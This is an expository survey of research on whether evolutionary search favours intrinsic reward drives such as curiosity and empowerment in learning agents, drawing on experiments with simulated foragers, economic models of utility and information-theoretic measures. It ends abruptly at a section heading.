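# Whether evolutionary search over learning agents selects general drives such as curiosity and empowerment

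## Outer loops, learning agents and drives

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Evolutionary search instead makes altered copies of whole agents, scores them and keeps the ones that score best. The two combine easily, and the oldest example is natural selection, which shaped animals that learn. An evolved learner finds some things rewarding from the start, such as food. Other built-in rewards are harder to explain. Animals and people explore places that hold nothing for them, fiddle with objects and try to control their surroundings, and psychologists group much of this under *intrinsic motivation*. The question here is whether a search over learning agents tends to build in rewards of that kind, and how widely useful those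 rewards are once found.

### Two searches, one inside the other

The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the combination of evolution and reinforcement learning as two loops. The outer loop starts from a random population of parents, varies them to make offspring, scores each offspring on a task, and picks the next population from both parents and offspring. The inner loop runs during the task, as the agent acts, observes the result, receives reward and learns.

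In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a foraging bird on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. The bird cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square, and as soon as it eats, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. In the inner loop, the bird learns over a life of 10,000 steps. It counts what followed each action in each situation, builds a model of its world from the counts, and takes whichever action the model predicts will bring the most reward. The outer loop changes only what the bird finds rewarding, runs whole lives again, and keeps the setting under which birds eat the most worms.

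The researchers sampled settings of two numbers, more finely where the results called for it, instead of evolving a population, because their framework covers only which reward function scores best and not how selection would get there. The result can therefore show that a drive would be beneficial, but it is little evidence of how easily a real evolutionary process would find one.

It also matters what each generation inherits. In the methods that Bai and colleagues call Darwinian, each new agent starts with its learned parameters wiped and inherits only settings such as the learning rate or reward weights. In the methods they call Lamarckian, it also inherits what its parent learned. The bird is Darwinian, since every life begins with an empty model and anything present at the start must come from the outer loop. Lamarckian inheritance makes it much harder to tell a drive from a habit that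 an ancestor learned, because both can be present at birth.

### Fitness, reward, value and behaviour

Four things in the bird's life are easy to confuse. Fitness is the score for the whole life, the number of worms eaten, and the bird has no access to it. Reward is a number that a fixed rule, the reward function, produces at every step. Value is the bird's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from its current position. Behaviour is what the bird does. Evolution selects reward functions by fitness, but where the bird goes depends on reward and what it has learned to predict about reward.

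Fitness and reward can differ even in how they are added up. The bird discounts later reward when it plans, so a worm now counts for more than a worm in a hundred steps, but the fitness score counts every worm the same.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the "agent" in reinforcement learning theory is only the part of an animal that does reward-based learning. Its "environment" covers the rest of the animal, including the circuits that generate reward signals. Textbook diagrams show reward arriving from the environment, but this does not imply an external trainer. All reward signals, for food as well as for curiosity, arise inside the organism, so "intrinsic" cannot simply mean "from within".

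The obvious reward function for the bird copies fitness, giving one point for a meal and nothing otherwise. Singh and colleagues found that birds with this function ate an average of 1.1 worms over a lifetime, while birds with no reward, which moved at random, ate 60.5. Birds with the best function in the search ate 408.7. That function gave a modest reward for eating and put almost seven times as much weight on doing what the bird had not done recently in the same situation.

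The food-only birds fail because their model treats what the bird can currently see as all there is to know. After eating at the end of one corridor, the bird predicts food there again, but the rules of the grid put the next worm somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. A reward for neglected actions makes it keep checking the other corridors, where it finds worms that its model would never have led it to.

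Selection can therefore favour an agent for a result that makes up only a small part of its reward, and in nature the result may be missing from the reward altogether. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked why people care about anything except successful descendants, if that is what evolution selects for. They answered, in a passage quoted by Singh and colleagues, that caring only about descendants would work best for an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world. An agent without that understanding benefits from valuing steps along the way, such as eating and sex.

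Singh and colleagues grant that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for an agent that lived long enough, in a stable world, with a learning method sure to arrive at the best behaviour. Their case for extra rewards rests on learners' limits, such as short lives, partial views and poor models. How far it applies to a much better learner is an important open question.

### The candidate drives

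A *drive* here is a reward for something other than fitness, built into the agent before it learns anything. Researchers have proposed various formal versions of curiosity and related drives, and *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) presents a typology of them.

The simplest drive is a novelty bonus like the bird's, which rewards the agent for states or actions it has never encountered or has not encountered recently.

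A prediction-error drive rewards the agent for surprise, the mismatch between what it expected and what happened. Many learning algorithms use their errors to correct themselves, but this is a drive only if the error also counts as reward, so that the agent seeks more of it. Belikov (2026), in the tutorial and research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such an agent can get stuck watching a source of noise, because noise never stops being surprising.

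Rewarding learning progress avoids that problem, at least in principle. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who began the computational work on curiosity in the early 1990s, proposed a reward based on *changes* in prediction error. As Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, this rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for predicting correctly. The agent then gets no reward for watching static on a screen, because its predictions of the static can't improve.

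With information gain, the reward is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty, rather than the size of its prediction error. An agent that already knows a coin is fair will still mispredict half the tosses, so its prediction error stays high, but its information gain is zero because it learns nothing about the coin.

The other candidates concern what an agent can do or has, more than what it knows. A control drive rewards an agent for being able to make things happen. In 1959, the psychologist Robert White argued for a general urge of this sort, which he tied to "competence", or effective interaction with the environment. The best-known formal version of a control drive is empowerment, which measures in bits how much information an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. A control drive can also trap an agent, as in Belikov's example of one that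 cannot stop using a switch because the switch has many settings and responds perfectly to control.

A resource drive rewards an agent for holding things that many later actions use up, such as energy, food or money. A rank drive rewards it for standing above other agents, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. These two drives are especially hard to tell apart from sensible strategies. Belikov sketches an environment in which every action uses energy and an agent low on energy can't reliably control its movements. An agent rewarded for control but not for energy would still have reason to recharge there, so it would seem to have a drive for energy. A true resource drive would be apparent only if the agent kept collecting after the extra stock had stopped being useful to it.

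### For its own sake, or as a means

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an individual does it for its own sake rather than as a step towards solving a practical problem, according to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), an earlier paper with the same main title as the bird study. An individual chooses instrumental behaviour, by contrast, only because it leads to something else that is rewarding. A bird has a drive if it searches corridors because searching itself brings reward, but not if it searches them because it has worked out that searching leads to worms. An observer may see no difference between the two.

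Secondary reinforcement is an intermediate case, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself through learning. Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on it in the 1940s. He treated hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain as primary, and held that everything else motivates through learned association with them. On his account, a rat is curious because its past exploring led to meals. Barto explains why most psychologists abandoned this account of curiosity. One reason is that children explore too soon after birth to have learned any such association.

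Removing the payoff distinguishes the cases in practice, because a learned reward fades unless the thing it predicts keeps turning up. If the worms disappear for good, a bird that explores to find worms should stop once it has learned that they are gone, while a bird with a novelty bonus keeps exploring until it dies. The test is not perfectly reliable, because a slow learner also takes a long time to stop. Researchers can often skip the test with a simulated agent by reading its reward function, but they can't do this with an animal.

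Whether the bird seeks novelty "for its own sake" also depends on which loop one considers. The bird simply finds novelty rewarding, but in the outer loop novelty is a means to worms, which in a real bird are a means to offspring. Singh and colleagues note that, strictly, even sex only predicts evolutionary success. Barto compares this to secondary reinforcement. Evolution makes an activity rewarding because it predicted reproduction over many lives, just as learning makes a stimulus rewarding because it predicted reward within one. He concludes that hunger and curiosity differ in degree. Eating leads to offspring through a fairly reliable chain that is much shorter and more certain than the one from play.

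Hunger is also a drive by the definition above. The dispute is about *generic* drives, which help in many environments, including some that had no role in selection.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that evolution selects for curiosity can mean that selection favours agents that explore, that it gives them a built-in reward for exploring, or that this reward is useful outside the environments that produced it. The same ambiguity applies to control. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

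The easiest claim to support is that selection favours exploratory *behaviour*. The randomly moving birds are enough evidence, because they had no drive or reward of any kind and still ate more than fifty times as many worms as the birds with a reward for food.

Showing that selection builds in a *reward* for exploring requires comparing that reward with other ways of getting the same behaviour. The bird experiment does this in part, since a novelty bonus beat random movement by nearly seven to one. But the search could combine only two features, eating and recency, and the researchers included recency because they expected persistent exploration to help. Recency also serves as a memory of where the bird has been, which the bird's model otherwise lacks. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal might do well on a reward for food alone.

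Another experiment in the same paper shows how exploration can come from a reward function that doesn't reward it directly. The agent has to open boxes to get food. Among the functions that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten, the best one put a tiny penalty on every hungry step. The agent's value estimates start close to zero for every action, so the estimate for each action it tries without success drops below those for untried actions, and the agent tries those next. Singh and colleagues report that this is an efficient way to explore. The best function overall also favoured opening boxes, and it did better. Rewarding box opening therefore helped in that world, but much less than a comparison with a naive food reward would suggest.

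Testing whether the reward is *general* requires environments that the outer loop never used. The bird's scores do not provide this test, because they come from 200 sampled worlds that follow the same rules as the worlds used in the search. Barto offers a theoretical reason to expect some generality. Selection can build in only what stayed constant over many generations, and must leave the rest, such as where food is this year, to learning. An organism's inner machinery, including its memory and expectations, stays fairly constant. Novelty and surprise are defined by that machinery, so they carry over to new environments.

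The same reasoning also predicts narrow rewards, because selection can equally exploit anything else that stayed constant across the ancestral environments. If they all contained boxes, for example, selection could favor a reward for opening boxes, which would be useless in an environment without them. Barto himself expects the best reward functions to depend on the range of tasks, and he doubts that one principle will account for all of intrinsic motivation.

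Researchers who have taken a position disagree mostly about the built-in reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, who ran the bird experiment, hold that selection favours rewards for exploration and play because limited learners do better with them. A rival view puts control over the future first. It goes back to White's concept of competence and is formalised as empowerment. Barto partly shares this view. He is convinced that control, more than prediction, drove the evolution of cognition, and he acknowledges that Schmidhuber would argue the reverse.

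The view that exploration needs no drive comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. If exploring early in a task leads to more task reward later, an agent with enough memory, trained on enough such tasks, can learn to explore to get that reward. People who hold this view can agree that selection favours exploration, but they deny that exploration needs a reward of its own.

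## The view that selection rewards exploration

The foraging bird illustrates a general theory. Singh and colleagues argue that selection builds in the rewards that make a particular kind of learner most successful across the environments it is likely to meet, and that these will often include rewards for exploring, playing and handling objects. The first claim is true almost by definition, but whether the second holds depends on what the learner is bad at.

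### The optimal reward framework

The theory starts with an agent, $A$, which covers the learning algorithm, its settings and whatever memory it has. The agent could have any reward function from some set $R_A$. It will live in an environment $E$, drawn from a distribution $P$ that gives the chance of each environment. A fitness function $F$ assigns one score to the agent's whole history $h$, meaning everything it observed and did in its life. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as

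$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

The expression picks the reward function in the set that gives agent $A$ the highest average lifetime score. For each reward function $r_A$, this score is averaged first over many lives in the same environment $E$, because chance makes lives differ, and then over environments, weighted by how often each one occurs.

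As long as the set includes the reward function that copies fitness, the optimal reward function never does worse, on average, than rewarding fitness directly. For example, if copying fitness yields an average of 50 meals a life, the optimal function yields at least 50, because copying fitness is itself optimal if no other function in the set does better.

The optimal reward function does at least as well on average as one that copies fitness, because it is the best in a set that includes the copy. This would hold even if the only alternative were a reward for standing still, so it doesn't favour exploration. Because the result concerns an average, the optimal function can still be disastrous in a rare environment. The theory is informative only in cases where another reward function does better than copying fitness, since only then would selection favour the alternative.

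### Half a life without food

A reward that copies fitness can do worse than other rewards when agents' lives are short. In the Boxes experiment, walls divide a grid of 36 squares into four rooms, and two of the four corners hold a box. To eat, the agent has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escapes. A closed box always holds food, and an open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The boxes stay in place throughout a life but may be in different corners in the next, so every agent has to learn its own routes.

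Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each was a table that gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status. The tables ignored where the agent stood, so none of them could encode the way to a box. For each table, they also tried a range of learning rates and rates of random action and kept the best result. This makes the comparison fairer, because a reward function could not rank low merely because the learner was badly tuned.

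In one condition, closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so no agent could score before then. The best reward function here penalized the agent 0.05 for every hungry step, but only 0.01 if a box was half-open. Eating brought a reward of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the other box. Until food appeared, the agent could reduce the penalty only by opening boxes, so it ran back and forth opening empty ones. When the food arrived, it already knew the routes and ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started slowly because they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

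Running between the boxes also got agents more food. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent that alternates eats more than one that waits. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly loitered beside one box. But a reward for a means, such as opening boxes, has to be the right size relative to the reward for the end, which here is eating. Agents with some of the other reward functions in the search kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best one, but scored lower because they didn't stop to eat.

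An alternative to a lasting reward is to give the learner a head start. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described "shaping rewards", extra rewards constructed so that the best behaviour stays the same. They amount to starting the learner with nonzero value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help here only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps in which handling boxes led to nothing. A reward that never fades avoids this problem. This is a good argument for a drive over an inherited bias, although it relies on the experimenters' decision to make handling boxes useless for a long period and then reliably useful.

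The drive that emerged is also not quite curiosity. The reward tables could include hunger and boxes but not novelty or learning, and the agent kept opening boxes long after it had nothing left to learn about them. Singh and colleagues fairly describe this as play and manipulation. No reward for novelty was tested, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

### How much the bird experiment proves

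The Foraging experiment did have a reward for something like novelty. Its reward function had two parts:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in situation $s$. Before weighting, the second part of the reward is 0 for repeating an action from the previous step, 0.5 for one from two steps ago, and 0.99 for one from a hundred steps ago. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's behaviour, so the search only had to find the best ratio. It found weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second part. With those weights, repeating an action after two steps adds more than three times as much reward as a meal.

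There are two problems with using the gap between this bird's 408.7 worms and the food-only bird's 1.1 to measure how strongly selection favours curiosity.

The experimenters put the recency feature into the search because they expected it to help. The search could still have given it a weight of zero or less, so the large positive weight shows that the feature helped this bird. It doesn't show that selection would pick recency over other rewards, or over a change to the bird's memory, because the search included neither.

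The other problem is that the bird's planner had no other means of exploring. It always took the action with the highest predicted value and acted at random only to break exact ties. Its model predicted that any action the bird had not yet tried in a given situation would change nothing, so untried actions could not attract a bird that cared only for food. The agents in Boxes took some random actions and could start with estimates that made untried actions look good, and there the best fitness-based reward was a serious competitor.

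A learner therefore scores 1.1 when it has no reason to explore and no way of exploring by accident. Random movement is a fairer baseline for the recency reward, which beat random movement by a much smaller margin. It would also be useful to test the planner with a food reward and an occasional random step. Optimism about untried actions would probably not be enough, because the worm keeps moving after the bird has tried everything and the optimism has run out.

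### Drives as repairs for limited learners

A bird with a better memory is the most informative comparison, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran it. They added an agent that keeps track of which corridor ends it has visited since its last meal and plans with that knowledge. It has no bonus for neglected actions. Over runs of 200,000 steps, it ate 0.1153 worms per step. The forgetful bird with the best recency reward ate 0.0745, random movement brought 0.0060, and the forgetful bird with a reward for food alone ate almost nothing. (The longer runs mean that these rates are not comparable with scores from 10,000-step lives.)

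The recency reward got the bird without memory about 65% of the way to the performance of the bird with memory. That is impressive for a reward function with only two parameters, paired with a model that predicts the food's location very poorly. It also means that the drive was an inferior substitute for memory. The bird with memory still explores corridors it hasn't checked, but it does so to find worms.

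Sorg and colleagues think this pattern is general. They claim that a reward different from the designer's goal helps a *bounded* agent, meaning one limited in computation, memory or learning method, and that the right reward depends on the limit. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from such a reward.

They tested this by varying only how many steps ahead the bird can plan, in another version of the same grid where it can see the worm. From the worst starting position a meal is eight steps away, so a bird that plans five steps ahead will sometimes foresee no reward from any action and move at random. They searched for the best mix of food and recency rewards separately for each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the bird doesn't plan, so no reward makes any difference. From depth eight upwards, a reward for food alone produces the best possible behaviour.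 At the depths in between, the recency reward helped a great deal, and in some cases it improved behaviour at least as much as planning two steps further.

A drive for exploration is therefore most useful to a moderately capable learner, one that can follow the drive but still needs it. As learners improve, the benefit should shrink to zero, at least in environments as small as this one.

Other limits call for other drives, including one that looks like the opposite of curiosity. In the Dark Room experiment, the bird's location sensor gives the same reading for two squares in the middle of the grid. A bird rewarded only for food keeps walking into the dark and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Here the search could reward or punish *model error*, a running measure of how wrong the bird's predictions have been in each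 place. This measure stays near zero where the bird's model has the odds right, even if the outcome is random, and rises where the model is wrong.

The best reward function gave model error a weight of −0.963, compared with 0.267 for eating and 0.047 for trying things the bird had rarely tried. A bird with this reward explores a little as it builds its model, then avoids the dark by taking the longer route. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, nearly as many as the best agent that avoids the dark room (0.0903) and far more than the bird rewarded only for food (0.0138). Selection here mostly favours an aversion to places the bird's model predicts badly. Curiosity about them would have been disastrous, because the model cannot represent what happens there.

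The same weights also did well in a second world, where a fan blows the bird away from the worm. With them, the bird got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 using weights fitted to that world and 0.0335 when rewarded for food alone. Sorg and colleagues call this a small, preliminary sign that such rewards carry over. The two worlds are similar, though, with the same learner, the same kind of food and the same solution of taking a detour.

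Exploration was irrelevant in their last experiment, which used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The usual reward penalizes every step. Rewarding the height of the tip worked better at every setting except the crudest, where the learner's representation of the arm was too coarse to use this reward.

Selection might fix a learner's weakness instead of favoring a drive that compensates for it. Most of these experiments didn't allow this, because the researchers held the learner fixed and varied only its reward. A real outer loop can change both, and which change it favors depends on the resources each requires. In Acrobot, for example, Sorg and colleagues could also improve the agent by giving it a finer-grained picture of the arm, but they found that from many starting points, improving the reward helped more than refining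 that picture further. In the Foraging grid, adding memory would have been the better fix, but it requires a different and more complicated learner, whereas the drive requires only two numbers.

Theory also gives some support to exploration bonuses. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that an agent can catch up with an ideal learner in polynomial time if it receives a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an action in the same situation. That bonus fades as the world becomes familiar, but the bird's bonus is permanent, which the bird needs because the worm keeps moving.

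### Rewards that evolve, and the line between intrinsic and extrinsic

None of these searches used a population that reproduces and mutates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) did, through genetic programming, which repeatedly copies, alters and selects small computer programs. Each program served as an agent's reward function.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) first stated the framework and introduced the test world. The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Fitness counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because functions that made water too attractive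 produced agents that drank and neglected to eat. The best functions penalized a hungry agent by 0.04 more if it was also thirsty.

Niekum's evolved programs beat both the fitness-based reward and the best function from that exhaustive search, in part because evolution could use any number instead of choosing from a fixed list. When he gave the programs up to four extra inputs of pure noise, progress slowed relatively little, so the search had apparently learned to ignore them. This partly answers the worry that good reward functions exist but evolution couldn't find them. However, the simulated world was tiny, and evolution produced a specific drive for water rather than a general one such as curiosity.

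Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, name three kinds of problem where evolving the reward is worthwhile: varied environments, environments that change during an agent's life, and short lives. William Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the gain in this work looks slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or the agents' lives are short. This pattern fits the Boxes result.

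A reward function can also improve without inheritance. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that uses an agent's own experience to adjust its reward function during its life. A reward that appears this way isn't a drive in the sense used here, because it wasn't present before the agent began learning. Selection could in principle favour the mechanism for adjusting rewards over any particular reward.

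Singh and his co-authors call the penalty for thirst in the water experiment an extrinsic reward and the reward for opening boxes an intrinsic one, which matches how people talk about drinking and playing. But the two rewards play the same role in their simulations and differ only in that thirst resembles a bodily need. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness, and the agent needs both to eat.

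Singh and colleagues accept this consequence in their later paper and, like Barto, place all such rewards on one continuum. They add that an activity's place in the reward function depends on the agent as well as the world, because the agent's learning determines how a reward affects its behaviour.

The continuum removes the mystery from intrinsic motivation, but it also weakens the claim that selection favours curiosity in particular. If curiosity is a useful means, like water, then it competes with every other useful means for a place in the reward function. Whether selection favours it depends on the learner and the environment. Later searches cover whole curiosity programs instead of one or two weights, so they give a better picture of this competition.

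### Why nature would reward means at all

The economists' case for valuing steps along the way, such as eating, rests on a formal model. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider a single decision. An agent can accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to reach, or reject it. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival and reproduction, with probability $p$, and rejecting leads to success with probability $q$. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It gets a noisy signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Call the estimated advantage of accepting $\delta$. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and evolution can also attach a value $y$ to the act of accepting itself, which is to say that it can make eating enjoyable. The agent then accepts whenever

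$$y + \delta > 0$$

whereas the ideal rule would be to accept whenever the *true* advantage, $p - q$, is above zero. If the agent's estimates were perfect, the best value of $y$ would be zero and the agent could care about nothing except success. Once the estimates are imperfect, the best $y$ is almost never zero.

Suppose an animal has never known a famine. It finds a meal that is risky to reach and estimates that going for it would lower its chance of success by two percentage points. But famines do occur, and in situations that look like this one, eating raises the chance by three points. A built-in reward of more than 0.02 for eating leads the animal to the right choice, even though its beliefs are still wrong. The reward can't be too large, because it also applies when the meal is truly too dangerous.

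Samuelson and Swinkels think it is vastly harder for evolution to improve an animal's beliefs than to adjust its preferences. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, selection will favour whoever eats the right amount, however complicated the biology of carrots. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, evolution would have to find the right wiring by trial and error among far more possibilities. The animal can't always learn what it needs either, since many generations of plenty may come before a famine.

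Their most useful point about curiosity is that the reward for an action should reflect only the part of its evolutionary value that the agent's own understanding misses. In their example, courtship needs no reward of its own if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The same reasoning applies to the bird with memory, which searched well for food without being rewarded for searching. An exploration drive should therefore evolve where exploring has benefits that the explorer cannot foresee. That is plausible for an infant, which does not know what knowledge it will need in ten years, but much less plausible for an adult looking for lost keys.

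Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, bases his argument on learning instead of mistaken beliefs. He considers a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If the payoffs are new, evolution can't program the right choice in advance, but it can give individuals a utility function based on the rate at which they produce expected offspring. Robson shows that this function, combined with a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities, lets them adapt quickly to whatever payoffs they meet.

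Samuelson and Swinkels infer from Robson's work that an individual that valued only descendants would have far too little data to learn from. It might have only a handful of offspring, years after the choices that mattered, and could hardly tell from them which of twenty foods was nourishing. An individual that finds certain nutrients rewarding gets feedback at every meal. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes the same problem in simulated animals. A large reward for each surviving offspring is so rare, and comes after so many unrewarded steps, that a learner is unlikely to discover it by chance.

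Both economic arguments explain why nature rewards means to reproduction, and both depend on what the agent doesn't know, as the computer experiments do. Neither explains much about exploration. Robson's individuals have to try unfamiliar options to learn about them, but in his account they do it because of the rule of thumb. The reward is for offspring or food, so a taste for nutrients would be enough for his argument.

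### What information is worth to a lineage

Biologists measure the benefit of a cue about the environment by how much it increases the long-run growth of a lineage, and they call this increase the *fitness value of information*. The measure descends from John Kelly's work on gambling, in which a tip about a race increases the long-run growth of the gambler's money by a definite amount. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces how Carl Bergstrom, Matina Donaldson-Matasci and others applied this idea to populations in changing environments.

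Suppose a plant can make two types of seed, one that survives only wet years and one that survives only dry years, and each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. If the plant can't predict the weather and makes only one type, it will eventually lose all its seeds in a single year. Its best strategy, which biologists call bet-hedging, is to make half of each, even though half the seeds die every year.

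Now add a cue, such as the temperature in autumn, that predicts the coming year correctly 90% of the time. The plant shouldn't trust it completely, because one wrong forecast would then wipe out the line. The best split puts 90% of the seeds into the type that the cue favours and 10% into the other. In nine years out of ten, 90% of the seeds survive, and in the tenth only 10% do. Survival multiplies from year to year, so the right average is the geometric one:

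$$0.9^{0.9} \times 0.1^{0.1} \approx 0.72$$

Without the cue the figure was 0.5, so the cue multiplies growth by about 1.44 in each generation. After ten generations, the lineage that uses it is about forty times larger than one that doesn't.

The gain can also be expressed in bits. Not knowing which of two equally likely years is coming is one bit of uncertainty. A cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of it, so the cue carries 0.53 bits of information about the year, and the gain is $2^{0.53}$, or about 1.44. As *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out, a cue raises the long-term growth rate over bet-hedging by exactly the mutual information between cue and environment, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect forecast would provide one bit, which is a twofold gain in every generation.

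The calculation measures the value of a cue, which is different from the value of a drive to seek cues. It seems to support the view that selection rewards exploration because information gain is one of the candidate drives, and information here directly increases the number of offspring. But the seeds are exposed to the autumn temperature without seeking it, and a fixed chemical response is enough to use it. The growth rate would be the same whether the plant responded by reflex, by planning or out of curiosity about the weather.

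If a lineage has to seek out a cue, the cue's benefit must also outweigh what the lineage loses by seeking it. In the seed example, a lineage that gave up more than about 31% of its offspring to get the forecast would do worse than one that hedged. Real margins may be smaller. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* models viruses that infect bacteria and compares a fixed strategy with one that responds to conditions. The responsive strategy drives out the fixed one when both are equally productive, but it dies out if collecting the information cuts the number of new viruses released from each burst cell from 15 to somewhere between 12 and 13.

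Information adds to growth only if it is relevant to survival. The 0.53 bits are about whether the coming year will be wet or dry, which determines which seeds live. An equally accurate cue about something that doesn't affect survival would carry just as much information but add nothing to growth, and an agent rewarded for information gain in general would pursue both equally. Selection would favor such a general drive only if useful information is common enough among the things an animal can find out, and if the animal can't tell beforehand which information will be useful.

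## The view that selection favours control over the future

An animal that can't predict which information will be useful probably can't predict which tools, places or allies it will need either. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Christoph Salge argue that such an animal benefits from keeping its options open. In their view, selection favours organisms with more control over what happens to them next, and they call their measure of this control empowerment.

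### A stand-in for fitness

Selection gives an organism very little feedback. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that a single wrong action can kill, and that a whole population can try only a small fraction of the possible behaviours. Evolution therefore can't prepare a response to every situation. An organism would benefit from a way to measure how well placed it is now, long before it dies or reproduces.

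Homeostasis partly meets this need. An animal that keeps its temperature within a range gets immediate feedback when it strays into the cold. But Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that evolution had to find each such variable separately for each kind of organism. They look for a measure that is *local*, meaning it can be calculated from the organism's present situation and near future, and *universal*, meaning the same formula applies to any body, so the old drive should still work if a lineage evolves a new limb or sensor.

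Their candidate is the number of things an organism could do. In the board game Othello, a player with no better plan does well to choose moves that leave many further moves available. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give an everyday example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues suggest that people decide this using an internal sense of preparedness, which stands in for future fitness, rather than by imagining their whole lives with and without a corkscrew.

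This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that a built-in reward should cover the part of an action's benefit that the agent doesn't recognise. An animal that can't foresee a need won't recognise the benefit of being ready for it.

### Counting options in bits

Let $A^n$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ the agent's sensor reading after the last of them. The agent's $n$-step empowerment is

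$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the later reading provides about the actions. The same measure gave the value of the autumn temperature to the plant. The maximum is over $p(a^n)$, all possible ways of choosing among action sequences, and information theorists call it the channel capacity. The basic version assumes that the agent commits to a whole sequence in advance. Empowerment measures what the agent *could* do, so an agent can have high empowerment while sitting still.

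The formula becomes much simpler if every action sequence has exactly one outcome. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known:

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n}) = H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$$

When outcomes are certain, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. Empowerment in such a world therefore depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes.

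In one example, an agent on a grid senses its own position and can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step. In the open, it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. Walls reduce this number.

| Situation | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open, one step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| At a dead end, one step | 2 | 1 bit |
| In the open, two steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
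| At the end of a straight corridor, two steps | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead, any number of steps | 1 | 0 bits |

In open space, an agent can choose from 25 two-step action sequences but reach only 13 outcomes, because going north then east ends in the same place as going east then north. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it cannot affect what happens, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid death without a separate reward for survival.

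Unreliable actions add less to an agent's empowerment. A switch with two settings provides 1 bit if it always moves to the setting the agent chooses, but only 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time.

Klyubin and colleagues see the same theme in money, rank and control. A rich person can take part in more activities, and a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates. In their later paper, they add the example of a bacterium surrounded by sugar, which can reach more places because it will live longer. On this account, pursuing resources and rank is instrumental to a single drive for control, which is close to what AI researchers call power-seeking.

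Empowerment does not explain unlimited hoarding, though. Suppose an agent can spend one coin or none at each of ten steps, and senses only how many coins it has left. With three coins it can finish with any number from zero to three, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. With ten coins it has eleven possible endings, or 3.46 bits. With a thousand coins it still has eleven, because it can spend at most ten. To keep collecting beyond ten coins, an agent would need a longer horizon or a true resource drive.

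### Acting as if, and evolving towards

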